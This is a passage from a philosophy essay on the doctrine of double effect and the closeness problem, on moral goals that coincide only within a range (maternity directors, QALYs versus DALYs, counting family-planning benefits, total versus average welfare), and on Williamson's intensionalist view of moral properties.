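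This view relies on a point that Elizabeth Anscombe made in *Intention* (1957). A single act has many true descriptions, and a person may do it intentionally under some of them but not others. Bennett (1980), in *Morality and Consequences*, gives the example of a man who pulls a trigger and so kills his wife. On Anscombe's view, pulling the trigger and killing her were the same act, but the man may have intended to pull the trigger without intending to kill her. McMahan (1994), in *Revising the Doctrine of Double Effect*, describes a pilot who intends to bomb some civilians but doesn't intend to bomb his cousins, because he doesn't know that they are among the civilians.

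McMahan's pilot is missing a piece of information. It is harder to say whether someone who knows that two descriptions apply to an act can intend it under only one of them. On Anscombe's account they can, because what people intend depends on which of their beliefs explain what they do. A director who hires a midwife to save four children knows that the salary bill will go up, but doesn't hire her for that reason.

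### Two bombers

According to the doctrine of double effect, an agent may sometimes cause a harm as a side effect even though causing the same harm as a means would be wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* traces the idea to Thomas Aquinas, who argued that a person may kill an attacker in self-defence if they intend only to stay alive. In a standard Catholic version, the act must be good or neutral in itself, the agent must intend only the good effect, the bad effect must not be the means to the good one, and the reason for allowing the bad effect must be proportionately serious. Many secular versions hold only that an intended harm needs a stronger justification than an equal harm that the agent merely foresees.

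The usual illustration involves two pilots in a just war. The terror bomber kills civilians to break the enemy's morale. The tactical bomber destroys a munitions factory and foresees that the raid will kill civilians nearby. Even if both raids are certain to kill the same number of people, defenders of the doctrine of double effect think that only the tactical bomber's raid can be permissible.

The American philosophers Dana Nelkin and Samuel Rickless make the two cases even more alike. In their version, quoted in a student essay called *The Doctrine of Double Effect*, both pilots bomb a munitions factory, and fallout from the explosion kills people who live near it. One pilot wants to destroy the factory, while the other wants the deaths because they will terrify the rest of the population into giving up. If this raid is the only one available, neither pilot can destroy the factory without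 killing the people near it, or kill them without destroying the factory. If the doctrine is true, pursuing the deaths is still worse.

Bennett tries to state exactly how the pilots' intentions differ. He asks whether each would have been less likely to go ahead if he had believed no civilians would die. The answer depends on which other beliefs we change. If we change nothing else, the terror bomber still expects morale to fall and the tactical bomber still expects to destroy the factory, so both go ahead. If we change everything each pilot thinks is causally connected to the deaths, the tactical bomber must also believe the factory will survive, because he thinks nobody can destroy it without killing civilians. Both pilots then call off their raids. The pilots act differently if the only other beliefs we change are those about what the deaths would cause. The terror bomber then expects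 no fall in morale and calls off his raid, while the tactical bomber still expects to destroy the factory and goes ahead.

Bennett accepts that this is a real difference, but can't see why it should matter morally. Each pilot would be glad to hear that many civilians had died, the terror bomber because of what the deaths will cause and the tactical bomber because they are evidence that he hit the factory. Each would also prefer to succeed without killing anyone. If a civilian survived, only the terror bomber would have a reason to drop another bomb on them. But Bennett points out that this difference matters only if the raid might not go as planned, and the doctrine is supposed to apply even when the deaths are certain.

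In *Contextualizing, Clarifying, and Defending the Doctrine of Double Effect*, Moschella (2023) argues that the difference matters because to intend something, even as a means, is to commit one's will to it and treat it as good, so that one has failed if it doesn't happen. On this view, the terror bomber counts other people's deaths as part of his success. Moschella also argues that the strictest moral rules have to concern what people intend, because nobody can avoid all unintended damage. Even spending an evening writing a philosophy paper can damage a friendship. This is a reason to limit absolute prohibitions to intended harms, but it has less force for the secular versions, which contain no absolute prohibition.

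### How little the terror bomber needs to intend

Bennett's more famous objection is that even the terror bomber may not intend to kill anyone. He begins with a politician who wants to prevent a trade union from striking in December. The politician breaks the union up, knowing that it will never recover, but he only needs it to be out of action for that month. He would have done the same even if he had expected it to recover in January. He seems to have intended the union's collapse in December and merely foreseen that the collapse would be permanent.

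Bennett generalises from this example. A person intends to produce an event with two features only if the person intends each feature. Destroying the union means putting it out of action in December and keeping it out of action afterwards. The politician didn't intend to keep it out of action afterwards, so he didn't intend to destroy it.

Killing people has the same structure. The terror bomber needs the civilians' bodies to be in a state that convinces the enemy, until the war ends, that they are dead. If he thought they would recover after the surrender, he would still drop the bombs. He knows they won't, but his plan doesn't depend on this. So, strictly, he intends only that they seem dead for a while, and he foresees their deaths as a side effect. By the same reasoning, an arsonist who burns down a building for the insurance money intends only that it be in ashes until the company pays.

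Bennett considers this result absurd, and concludes that the idea of intending something as a means has no clear theoretical basis that fits our judgements about particular cases. He also discusses Gilbert Harman's suggestion that a person who has never distinguished between two effects can't intend one without the other. This would cover an unreflective bomber, but not one who had learned the distinction from Bennett's lecture, and it would be strange if attending a lecture could make a bomber's raid permissible.

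Philippa Foot had already noticed the difficulty. In a passage that Fischer, Ravizza and Copp quote in *Quinn on Double Effect*, explorers trapped in a cave want to use dynamite on a fat man who is stuck in its mouth. They say they don't want to kill him, "only to blow him into small pieces". Foot thought defenders of the doctrine would rightly reject this excuse because his death is too close to what the explorers are aiming at, but would find it hard to say what counts as too close. Philosophers call this the problem of closeness. In another example, from *Plans and their Accomplishment*, a man accepts a commission to shoot the first mammal he sees in a zoo one night. The first one he sees is the zookeeper, and the man argues at his trial that he intended to kill a mammal but not a human being.

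These examples leave defenders of the doctrine with a dilemma. If intentions are as fine-grained as descriptions, the doctrine would condemn very few killings because, as McMahan points out, people hardly ever need a death itself, in the strictest sense, to get what they want. If intentions are coarser, so that people intend everything they know to be inseparable from their means, the tactical bomber intends the deaths as well, because he knows that he can't destroy the factory without causing them. The pilots' two aims then count as one, and the doctrine no longer distinguishes between the raids. *Will the Real Closeness Problem Please Stand Up?*, a survey of versions of the objection, concludes that the strongest one may be a dilemma and that nobody has solved it.

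Some defenders accept very fine-grained intentions. Moschella holds that people intend only their end and the means they consider necessary to it, and that everything else is a side effect, even if it is certain and causally inseparable from what they intend. On this view, a soldier who throws himself on a grenade intends to absorb the blast with his body but doesn't intend to die. This seems right about the soldier, but the terror bomber can describe his own plan in a similar way.

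### Causing a death and constituting it

Fitzpatrick (2006), in *The Intend/Foresee Distinction and the Problem of "Closeness"*, begins his reply by asking how the terror bomber plans to make the civilians look dead. The obvious answer is by killing them. A miracle might have made them look dead in some other way, but the bomber could not control miracles and chose lethal bombs. So the civilians' deaths are his means of making them look dead, and he intends those deaths.

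The bomber could answer that he intends only that the bombs hit people hard enough to make them look dead. Fitzpatrick responds by distinguishing between causing a harm and constituting it. Turning a runaway trolley away from a crowd and onto a side track causes the death of a person further down that track. The turning and the death are separate states of affairs, so someone can aim at one and not the other. But when the explorers blow the man in the cave to bits, his being blown to bits constitutes his being killed rather than causing it. Fitzpatrick argues that people who know this can't aim at one without aiming at the other, just as nobody can aim at a spot on a target without aiming at the target.

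The distinction between causing a harm and constituting it gives plausible results in many cases. Destroying a factory causes the deaths of its neighbours but doesn't constitute them, so the tactical bomber needn't intend them. Similarly, a woman who cuts an attacker to escape may foresee that he will bleed to death the next day, but the cut only causes his death. If a pilot obliterates a district to kill one militant hiding there, however, destroying the district does constitute destroying the people in it. Fitzpatrick makes an exception for relations that depend on conventions. Under a university's rule, an F may constitute losing financial aid, but a teacher who dislikes the rule can give a student a deserved F without intending the loss.

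In the maternity service, the survival of the same four children constitutes both the rise in births and the fall in deaths. On this account, a director who knows that the total is fixed can't intend one change without intending the other, so the directors' intentions can't make their actions differ in permissibility. The pilots' goals, by contrast, coincide only because destroying the factory causes the deaths, so Fitzpatrick can treat them as separate aims even though neither pilot can achieve one without the other.

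The account is less clear about goals like obeying God and doing good, which might coincide in every possible situation. If an act is good because God commands it, its goodness may consist in being commanded, and someone who knew this could not intend to obey without intending to do good. The two aims could be distinct if God instead commands the act because it is good, since the command then looks more like a response to its goodness.

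According to the student essay, Nelkin and Rickless object that Fitzpatrick hasn't defined constitution, and that a theory needs a definition to classify new cases. Fitzpatrick admits he has no definition and doubts that one is possible. He thinks the account is still useful because it explains the clear cases, just as we can tell day from night despite dusk. This is a reasonable answer for the man in the cave, but it gives little guidance about obeying God, where it is hard to know what constitutes what.

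Pruss (2020), in *Quinn, Double Effect and closeness*, rejects the principle behind the account. He argues that intention is hyperintensional, so a person can intend a thing under one description but not under another description of the same thing. If Pruss is right, the directors may have different intentions after all. But then the excuse Foot thought ridiculous is available again, and defenders of the doctrine need another way to reject it.

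In *What Have I Done?*, Chappell (2013) (not the Richard Chappell who distinguishes fortunate motives from fitting ones) suggests relying on our ordinary shared understanding of what counts as a given action. Most people would say that blowing a man to bits counts as killing him, however the explorers describe it to themselves. They would also say that saving a child and preventing the child's death are the same action, so this approach probably treats the directors alike too.

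### Involving people in what harms them

The American philosopher Warren Quinn tried to avoid the problem by changing the doctrine. According to the abstract of Quinn (1989), *Actions, intentions, and consequences*, his version counts against any choice that involves a direct intention to affect someone in a way that will harm them, whether or not the harm itself is intended. He calls this direct agency. The terror bomber must at least intend his bombs to hit the civilians, even if he doesn't intend them to die, because his plan depends on what happens to them. The tactical bomber's plan would work just as well if the civilians were somewhere else. Quinn thinks harmful direct agency is harder to justify because the agent presumes, offensively, that the victims are available for his purposes.

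On this version, the terror bomber's aim is just as hard to justify if he wants the civilians only to seem dead until the war ends as if he wants to kill them, because both aims involve the same people in the same explosion. A goal that uses the victims can still be harder to justify than one that doesn't, even if nobody can achieve one without the other. Nelkin and Rickless criticize other repairs to the doctrine, but in *Three Cheers for Double Effect* (2014) they build their own secular version on Quinn's distinction.

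Pruss argues that an agent can also redescribe the involvement. The explorers might say that they don't intend to do anything to the man, and want only to disperse the molecules blocking the exit. These molecules happen to make up his body, but the explorers would have used dynamite on any other obstacle too. To reject this excuse, Quinn needs a principle on which people who intend to disperse the molecules also intend to do something to the man. Such a principle would solve the original problem without Quinn's revision.

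McMahan objects that Quinn's version of the doctrine leaves out cases it should condemn. Suppose you ask your wealthy uncle to go out in the rain and close your car windows, and lightning kills him, though the risk was one in a million. You involved him in your plan and he died as a result, but you did nothing wrong. Quinn could exclude this case, because he applies his doctrine only to acts that would violate someone's rights whatever the agent intended. Now suppose you sent him out hoping that lightning would kill him, so that you would inherit his money. McMahan thinks the doctrine ought to condemn this, but Quinn's version doesn't apply, because asking someone to close a car window doesn't violate their rights.

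According to the student essay, Nelkin and Rickless make a more general criticism, that all attempts to solve the problem of closeness assume the doctrine is true because it is wrong to aim at evil. If "evil" means something morally wrong, the explanation is circular, since it is supposed to explain why the act is wrong. If it means something bad for someone, aiming at it is often permissible, as when surgeons amputate limbs to save lives. So even with a perfect test of what people intend, defenders of the doctrine would still have to explain why intentions matter.

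### Judging the act or judging the agent

The American philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson argued that an agent's intentions don't determine whether an act is permissible. In her example, a pilot asks whether he may bomb a munitions factory near a children's hospital. Thomson thought it would be very odd to reply that it depends on what he would intend in dropping the bombs. In her view, the answer depends on facts about the factory, the children and the war, which he can't learn by examining his own intentions.

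T. M. Scanlon developed a similar view in *Moral Dimensions* (2008). As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises it, a person's intention doesn't make an otherwise permissible act impermissible, but it can explain what was wrong with their reasoning. Bennett similarly argues that intentions matter for judging what people have done, but not for deciding what to do.

On Scanlon's view, whether Nelkin and Rickless's pilots may bomb the factory depends on whether the military value of destroying it justifies the deaths. If it does, either pilot may drop the bomb, though the one who wants the deaths has a terrible reason for doing so. If it doesn't, the other pilot's better intention won't make the raid permissible. A terror raid on a town with no factory is different, because nothing of military value is there to justify it. This difference may explain much of the appeal of the traditional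 example, in which the pilots choose different targets. Moschella reports that the philosopher Uwe Steinhoff objects more generally that the standard pairs of cases differ in more than intention, and that he sees no difference in permissibility when everything else is the same.

A theory can keep much of the doctrine without referring to intentions. On the view in *Objective Double Effect*, benefits to some people count less in favour of an act, or not at all, if they come at the expense of others. Applied to the shared raid, this view would give the same result for both pilots, counting the loss of the factory in the raid's favour and discounting any advantage that comes from terrifying the survivors.

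Our judgements about what people intend may not be independent evidence either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes research by Joshua Knobe which found that people are more likely to call a result intentional when they disapprove of it. Suppose one driver turns a trolley onto a workman to spare a rare wildflower, and another does it to save five people. The workman's death isn't a means to either driver's goal, so if you think that only the first driver intended it, your disapproval may be affecting your description. Likewise, people may say that the tactical bomber doesn't intend the deaths partly because they already think his raid is permissible.

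FitzPatrick (2003), in *Acts, intentions, and moral permissibility*, replies that Thomson's objection rests on a misunderstanding. He thinks the doctrine, properly stated in terms of types of act, doesn't make permissibility depend on facts about a particular agent's character. McMahan's example of the uncle is perhaps a stronger reply. If intentions never affect permissibility, a nephew who hopes lightning will strike his uncle may send him out to the car, since anyone else may. Scanlon's supporters can accept this and say that the nephew is contemptible but has imposed only a trivial risk. That answer is defensible, but it is uncomfortable if lightning does strike the uncle. Intention also helps determine what kind of act some acts are. For example, it is wrong to promise to repay a loan if you don't intend to, though a sincere promise in the same words would be fine. But most acts, including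 hiring a midwife, aren't like this.

The doctrine restricts intentional harm, so it gives no reason to object when either maternity director hires her. To test it on goals like theirs, we have to reverse them. Suppose one saboteur wants as few live births on the ward as possible, another wants as many deaths as possible, and each cuts the power to the delivery rooms. If every difference in description marked a difference in intention, the first saboteur could claim that the deaths were only a side effect. Nobody would accept this, and Quinn and Fitzpatrick designed their repairs to rule out this kind of excuse.

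Defenders of the doctrine therefore have good reason to treat two goals alike when the same events fulfil both. They can more plausibly distinguish between goals that different events fulfil, even when circumstances make the events inseparable. For example, one pilot might bomb a factory to destroy it, and another to kill the people who live beside it. If Thomson and Scanlon are right, even this difference in aim is a reason to think worse of the pilot who wants the deaths, but not to forbid him a raid that the other pilot may carry out.

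## The view that the difference lies in cases where the goals come apart

Very few pairs of goals have the same outcomes in every possible situation. The two maternity directors agree about everything that can happen to 1,000 pregnancies, but they would disagree if the number of pregnancies could change. On a fifth view, this is why one of their goals can seem worse. Someone who finds it bleak to aim at fewer deaths is judging what that aim would favour in situations the example leaves out.

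People who hold this view agree with consequentialists that two goals have the same worth if the same outcomes would satisfy them in every situation. But they can accept that the ordinary reaction to the directors is often sound, because in some situations an outcome would satisfy one director's goal and not the other's. So they can explain the reaction without claiming that moral terms are hyperintensional.

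### When the number of pregnancies can change

Suppose the directors receive money they can spend outside the ward. They could leave things as they are, fund contraception for women whose pregnancies would be especially risky, or fund fertility treatment, which leads to more twins and so more complications.

| Policy | Pregnancies | Live births | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 1,000 | 990 | 10 |
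| Contraception | 600 | 596 | 4 |
| Fertility treatment | 1,500 | 1,480 | 20 |

The births director ranks fertility treatment first and contraception last, while the deaths director ranks the three policies in the opposite order. Deaths still equal pregnancies minus births, but the number of pregnancies now depends on the policy. The directors disagree whenever one policy has both more births and more deaths than another.

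Neither ranking is attractive when taken to extremes. The deaths director's ideal is a year with no pregnancies. The births director would prefer 2,000 births and 1,000 deaths to 1,480 births and 20 deaths. If the directors compared the shares of pregnancies that end in birth or death instead of the counts, they would agree again, and both would choose contraception. But they would also prefer a single successful pregnancy to 1,480 births and 20 deaths.

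Letting the total vary also makes the size of k matter in practice. When the total was fixed, everyone who valued a year at b − kd ranked the years in the same order, and k affected only which years they called good. Now, if a pregnancy that never happens counts for nothing, changing nothing is worth 990 − 10k, contraception 596 − 4k and fertility treatment 1,480 − 20k. Fertility treatment is best if k is below 49, contraception is best if k is above about 66, and changing nothing is best in between. So two people who disagree about whether a year with 985 births was good may be disagreeing about how many births would make up for a death, which is a disagreement about outcomes even though no choice on the ward could reveal it.

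So far, "deaths" has meant deaths before or at birth. A director who wanted to minimise all deaths, whenever they happen, would have a much stranger goal. Everyone who is conceived eventually dies, so the only way to reduce the total number of deaths is to reduce the number of conceptions. Saving a newborn only postpones a death, and may add others if the child grows up to have children. This director would therefore have good reason to hand out contraceptives but none to hire the midwife.

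An early death is a comparative harm, meaning it is bad compared with the longer life the person would otherwise have had. The blog post *Worthless Harm-Prevention and Non-Existence* (2019) concludes that there is no reason to prevent such a harm by means that also prevent the happy life. A midwife who prevents an early death saves the child's life, whereas contraception prevents both the death and the life. Each lowers the count of early deaths by one, so someone who looks only at the count will miss this difference and treat them as equally good.

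### Counting deaths among people who never exist

Health researchers have made a similar comparison in practice. *How not to count the health benefits of family planning* (Zionts and Millum, 2021) criticises two influential sets of estimates. One comes from a study group that the World Health Organization helps to coordinate. The group modelled the effects of spending about $5 more per person each year on the health of women and children in 74 countries, and estimated that this would prevent 147 million child deaths by 2035. It attributed 69 million of these to health services such as treatment for diarrhoea, and the other 78 million to family planning, which would take up only 4% of the additional cost.

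Some of the 78 million children would live because longer gaps between births are associated with healthier children. But most of the deaths would be avoided because the children would never exist. A planner who wanted only to prevent child deaths would therefore put contraception ahead of medicine.

The other set of estimates, from the Disease Control Priorities Network, shows roughly what this leaves out. Meeting 90% of the unmet need for contraception in 75 countries would prevent almost 28 million births a year, along with 440,000 deaths of newborns and 473,000 deaths of older children. These deaths equal about 3% of the prevented births, so around 27 million of the children not born each year would have survived early childhood. The estimates count preventing the short lives as a benefit without counting the loss of these longer lives as a harm.

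Zionts and Millum argue that this way of counting is antinatalist in effect, meaning that it treats bringing people into existence as bad on balance. If a short life counts as a loss and a long life counts for nothing, every additional pregnancy has a negative expected value, because the child might die young. The same method would count against curing infertility. The Guttmacher Institute, which studies reproductive health, estimates that treating all women with chlamydia and gonorrhoea in poorer countries would prevent 3 million cases of infertility. Some of the resulting pregnancies would end in stillbirths or early deaths, which the method would record as harm done by the treatment.

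Zionts and Millum doubt that the researchers meant to endorse any of this. They think the researchers treated decisions about who will exist like decisions about people who will exist anyway. They recommend leaving out deaths averted because someone never exists, unless analysts both count everyone else who would have existed and explain how much weight these possible people should get. This is not an argument against contraception, which also saves women's lives and lets people choose whether to have children.

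In a hospital, each death prevented is a life saved, so a planner can use one number for both. The fault in "prevent child deaths" as a statement of what most people want appears only when the planner compares the hospital with a family planning clinic, which can prevent child deaths by preventing births. This makes the fifth view's diagnosis plausible, because a goal that looked harmless had a serious fault outside the cases where it is usually applied. It is weaker evidence about why people react as they do to the maternity directors, since few of those people were probably thinking about contraception.

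### Maximising health and minimising its loss

Health economists commonly use two units to compare treatments. A quality-adjusted life year, or QALY, is a year of life in full health, and a year in worse health counts as a fraction of one. A disability-adjusted life year, or DALY, is a year of healthy life lost to illness, disability or early death. Maximising QALYs seems like the same goal as minimising DALYs.

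In *Adjusting life for quality or disability*, Airoldi and Morton (2009) compare a planner who wants to maximise health with one who wants to minimise disability. Even if the planners agree about how bad each illness is, they will rank some treatments differently because of how analysts usually calculate DALYs. Analysts measure the years lost to a death by how much longer a person of that age could expect to live, and a 65-year-old can expect to reach a greater age than a 35-year-old.

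Airoldi (2007) gives an example in *Gains in QALYs vs DALYs averted*. A woman will die at 35 after living with a disease that reduces her quality of life to 0.8. A treatment would give her another 30 years at a quality of 0.5, a gain of 15 QALYs. Without it, she loses 7 healthy years to the disease and 45 to death, because a 35-year-old can expect to reach 80, for a total of 52 DALYs. With it, she loses the same 7 years, 15 to worse health after 35, and 18 to death, because a 65-year-old can expect to reach 83, for a total of 40 DALYs. The treatment therefore averts only 12 DALYs, 3 fewer than the QALYs gained, because the age used to count the years lost to death rises from 80 to 83.

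Minimising DALYs can lead to disturbing choices. Suppose a planner can give one more year of life, at a quality of 0.1, to either a man of 45 or a man of 65. Each would gain 0.1 QALYs. But treating the younger man averts 0.02 DALYs, while treating the older man adds 0.16. A planner who minimised DALYs would let the older man die even if there were enough money to treat both.

Airoldi and Morton propose measuring everyone's losses against the same age T, which must be higher than anyone could reach. They prove, in a paper that also appears as a chapter of Airoldi (2014), *Essays on healthcare priority setting for population health*, that the two goals then coincide. If H is the health a person has over a lifetime and D is the health that person loses, then

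H + D = T,

so any gain in health is an equal reduction in loss. If T is 120, for example, the woman's treatment reduces her DALYs from 92 to 77, which is the same 15 as before. The choice between the two perspectives becomes, as they put it, "merely stylistic".

But their proof is about changes to the lives of a fixed set of people. In a population of n people, total health and total loss add up to nT, just as births and deaths add up to the number of pregnancies. A new child who will live to 80 in full health adds 80 QALYs, an improvement, and T − 80 DALYs, a deterioration.

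Campbell (2025) examines this problem in *Ethical Challenges in Using DALYs to Inform Health Interventions*. The 2015 Global Burden of Disease study used a standard life expectancy of 86.6 years, so a child who lives to 80 adds 6.6 DALYs. Suppose curing a couple's infertility averts 5 DALYs for the couple. Once we include the child, the cure counts as a net harm of 1.6 DALYs, although it is better for some people and worse for nobody. Airoldi and Morton's repair makes the two goals consistent for existing patients, but it would increase the conflict between them over new people. If T is 120, the same child adds 40 DALYs.

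The disagreement is greatest over human extinction. A commission on threats to global health intends to assess extinction in DALYs. If humanity survives, heart disease and back pain will go on adding DALYs for centuries, and the total will eventually exceed the number lost in an extinction. Campbell points out that a planner who wanted to minimise the total might therefore have a reason to hasten extinction, while a planner who wanted as many healthy years as possible would want to prevent it. Campbell thinks this makes the second goal more suitable for the commission, but that goal also has an odd implication: the non-existence of a healthy person counts as a loss of health, even though nobody loses anything.

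### Different people in the same numbers

One goal can also be achieved without the other when the number of people stays the same. During the Zika epidemic of 2015 and 2016, health agencies advised some couples to delay pregnancy, because infection can cause microcephaly, in which a child's brain doesn't develop fully. If a couple followed the advice, they might have a healthy child instead of one with microcephaly. QALYs would rise and DALYs would fall. But the healthy child would come from a different egg and sperm, and so would be a different child. As Campbell notes, the policy could succeed without making any child healthier than that child would otherwise have been.

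This is an example of what the philosopher Derek Parfit called the non-identity problem. In a hospital, "make people healthier" and "have healthier people" require the same treatments. But in the Zika case, a planner who cared only about improving the lives of particular children would not see the delay as benefiting them.

Some economists avoid these problems by restricting which QALYs they count. In *Valuing infertility treatment*, Keller and Chambers (2022) argue that economists designed QALYs to measure improvements in patients' health, and that creating someone doesn't improve that person's health. They also point out that anyone who credits fertility treatment with a child's QALYs should subtract the QALYs of children whom contraception prevents. They favour Luyten's rule, which counts the QALYs of future lives only if those lives would exist whatever treatment people chose.

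The rule limits analysts to cases where maximising health and minimising its loss can coincide. It works well for a treatment given late in pregnancy, because the child has already been conceived. It is much harder to apply to large policies with distant effects. Parfit argued that any such policy changes who meets whom and when they conceive, so after a century or two there may be nobody who would have existed whichever policy was chosen. If the rule is about particular people, planners who followed it would then ignore nearly everyone in the distant future.

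### Total and average well-being

Moral philosophers face the same choice when they ask how to measure a population's welfare. Total well-being equals average well-being multiplied by the number of people. If policy can't change that number, anything that raises the total raises the average in proportion, so people who maximise the total and people who maximise the average agree about every policy and gamble.

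Parfit showed how far the two goals can diverge when the number of people varies. He imagined a world in which Adam and Eve are the only people and have wonderful lives. In a second world, they have the same lives, but there are also a quadrillion other people whose lives are almost as good. The average quality of life is slightly lower in the second world, so someone who maximises the average must call that world worse. Campbell calls this absurd, and most people would agree.

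Maximising the total also has a drawback. Ten people with a well-being of 90 each have a total of 900, while a thousand people with a well-being of 1 each have a total of 1,000. Maximising the total therefore means choosing the second population, although everyone's life there is barely worth living. Parfit called this kind of conclusion repugnant.

*Population axiology* (Greaves, 2017) reports that philosophers have drawn up several lists of conditions that seem hard to reject, and have proved that no theory of how to compare populations can satisfy all the conditions on any of these lists. The fifth view can explain why two goals that agree within a range differ in worth, but we need such a theory to determine which is better. Someone who sees no value in creating happy people but thinks early deaths are bad might side with the deaths director even when that director chooses contraception.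 Someone who thinks creating a life is as good as saving one will side with the births director in most cases.

### Taking a goal into a new situation

How much these other situations count against a person depends on whether they hold the goal as an end or as a means. In *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, Yudkowsky imagines someone who is about to drive to a supermarket for chocolate when the radio reports that an earthquake has destroyed all the chocolate there. The person wanted the car keys only for the drive, and the drive only for the chocolate, so they take the keys back out of their pocket.

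A director who wants fewer deaths so that more children will live should stop aiming at fewer deaths when offered contraception, because fewer deaths would no longer mean more living children. But if the director's end is the absence of deaths, contraception is a new way to achieve it, by reducing births, and the director has as much reason to fund it as to hire a midwife. Someone who holds a goal as an end keeps applying its whole ranking of outcomes in a new situation, including the parts that never made a difference before.

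The Canadian philosopher G. A. Cohen made a similar point about moral principles. *Cohen on facts and principles* (2003) sets out his argument that if a fact gives us a reason to accept a principle, then a more basic principle explains why the fact matters, and we would still accept the basic principle if the fact were false. Cohen thought that these explanations soon end in a principle that doesn't depend on any facts. For example, "the ward should minimise deaths" depends on the fact that the number of pregnancies is fixed. A director can accept it because of a more basic principle, such as "children should have the chance to live". When the number of pregnancies is no longer fixed, the director should give up the first principle and keep the second.

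So the fifth view predicts that people will object much more strongly to a questionable goal held as an end than to one held as a means, which seems correct. People don't mind a hospital having a target for reducing deaths, because they assume the staff would ignore it if meeting it required them to discourage pregnancies. That assumption isn't always safe, since staff whose pay depends on the target may keep pursuing it after it stops serving its purpose, for example by transferring difficult cases elsewhere.

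It can be hard to know what a person's goal implies for situations they have never considered. If a director said "I want as few deaths as possible" and someone suggested contraception, the director would probably be baffled and reply that they obviously meant deaths among children already on the way. That goal is different from the one the words express, and on this view it is a better one. Critics of the director's words may therefore be objecting to a ranking the director doesn't hold.

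Experts' stated goals can be an equally unreliable guide. In *Evaluating Cost-effectiveness of Interventions That Affect Fertility and Childbearing*, Goldhaber-Fiebert and Brandeau (2015) reviewed 108 studies and found that researchers often chose to count outcomes in ways that favoured whatever they were studying. *Whose QALYs Count in Cost-Effectiveness Analyses?* (2014), an earlier conference abstract by the same two researchers, reports that studies of treatments meant to increase fertility tended to count the QALYs of the resulting children, while studies of treatments meant to reduce fertility tended to ignore them. The researchers who ran these studies would all say that they wanted to measure gains in health, but their practice suggests that this goal didn't commit them to any particular view about extra births.

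When we assess what people care about, we take account of what they would do in other situations, including ones that will never arise. We think less of Kant's shopkeeper because he would cheat if it paid, even if it never does. Such situations don't matter when choosing which target the ward should adopt this year, provided that the range of situations it will face really is fixed. If the deaths director will never control a budget for contraception, the ward will run exactly as it would under the births director.

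### Goals that coincide everywhere

If a goal's worth depends on what it would favour across all possible situations, then two goals that favour the same outcomes in every possible situation can't differ in worth. Directors who look at shares instead of counts test this well, because no change in the number of pregnancies could make their goals favour different outcomes. Once we see this, much of the feeling that one director is kinder or more morbid does seem to disappear, as the fifth view predicts.

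The feeling is harder to dispel in other cases. Many people would give more credit to Peter, who visits his neighbour because the neighbour is lonely, than to Ruth, who goes because God commands it, even if God necessarily commands all good acts and no others. A defender of the fifth view has to explain this away. One explanation is that people don't fully accept the assumption about God. We are used to commands that can be cruel, and we may still imagine that Ruth would obey one. Similarly, it is hard to think about the director who loves birth certificates without picturing a drawer full of certificates for children who don't exist. Those two goals really can have different outcomes, so that reaction doesn't threaten the view.

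Another probable reason people prefer Peter is that they worry Ruth would do something cruel if she wrongly believed that God had commanded it. But a defender who relies on this worry is no longer defending the same view. Even when Ruth is mistaken, the same outcomes satisfy both goals, since her cruel act would be neither good nor commanded by God. The outcomes that satisfy their goals therefore can't explain the difference in how she and Peter would act on false beliefs.

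Those who think worth depends on what a person values can also accept nearly all of the fifth view's claims about births and deaths, but they think it reverses the explanation. They would say the deaths director would choose contraception because the director doesn't value the children's lives, and the bad choice is only a symptom of that. Likewise, the shopkeeper would cheat because he cares only about profit. When two goals could lead to different outcomes, both accounts usually predict the same reactions, since people who value different things will make different choices in some situations.

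The views give different verdicts only when the two goals would lead to the same acts in every possible situation. Suppose Ruth could never be mistaken about what God commands, and Peter could never be mistaken about what is good. Someone who still thinks more of Peter may say that he cares about his neighbour and Ruth does not. A defender of the fifth view has to answer that this judgement is an error that comes from habit, because in ordinary cases such differences in motive do lead to different acts.

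## Whether "good" and "ought" can distinguish necessarily equivalent things

Anyone who admires Peter more than Ruth, even when neither could be mistaken, distinguishes doing what is good from doing what God commands, although the same acts would satisfy both goals in every possible situation. Intensionalists deny that these are two different things. They hold that facts that obtain in all the same possible situations are the same fact, and that properties that belong to the same things in every possible situation are the same property. Hyperintensionalists think that some facts or properties are distinct even when they are equivalent in this way.

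Most philosophers accept that "believes" can distinguish necessarily equivalent things, since a child can believe that a figure has three sides without believing that it has three angles. It is less clear whether "good", "right" and "ought" can, because they seem to describe what people should do and want, not how people think about it.

### Williamson's case for one property

In *Moral Anti-Exceptionalism*, the Oxford philosopher Timothy Williamson (2021) presumes that moral language does not need special treatment. A theory of properties that works for being a nurse or being a prime number should also work for being morally wrong, unless someone gives a good reason to make an exception.

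The theory he favours assigns a property to every predicate, however complicated, and a state of affairs to every sentence. It also specifies when these are identical. For any states P and P\*, and any properties Q and Q\*,

P = P\* if and only if □(P ↔ P\*), and

Q = Q\* if and only if □∀x(Qx ↔ Q\*x).

The box means "necessarily", so the second line means that Q and Q\* are the same property if and only if, in every possible situation, whatever has one also has the other. A parallel principle covers relations. Together, these principles give each predicate exactly one property.

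Williamson defends the theory for its simplicity and strength. It also suits mathematics. Mathematical induction, for example, applies to any property that 0 has and that n + 1 has whenever n has it, and mathematicians don't check whether the property is of a special metaphysical kind. Probability theorists use the same structure when they treat an event as a set of possible outcomes.

Treating necessarily equivalent things as identical has some odd results. Having three sides is the same property as having three angles. Fermat's Last Theorem and the fact that all cats are cats both hold in every possible situation, so they are a single state of affairs. Williamson accepts this and attributes the apparent difference to the sentences, which play very different roles in our thinking.

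Suppose that torturing children for fun is necessarily wrong. Every possible act of torturing children for fun is then an act of wrongly torturing children for fun, so by the second principle the two are the same property. By the first principle, the state of affairs in which torturing children for fun is wrong is the same as the one in which 7 is prime. Williamson calls this "strange, but true". He thinks the difference between the moral and the non-moral lies in our words and thoughts, not in what they refer to.

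These identities depend on a particular moral claim being necessary, so someone who thought that torture for fun could have been permissible would have no reason to accept them. They also don't make morality less real. If a property has both a moral and a non-moral name, that is no more reason to call it non-moral than moral.

Williamson's argument concerns which theory is best overall, so it can't show that finer distinctions are impossible. He describes his theory as a controversial hypothesis. He objects that its rivals have too many adjustable parts, which lets them fit almost any intuition without explaining much. Very fine-grained theories also face the Russell–Myhill paradox, a relative of Russell's paradox about sets, and have to add restrictions to avoid it.

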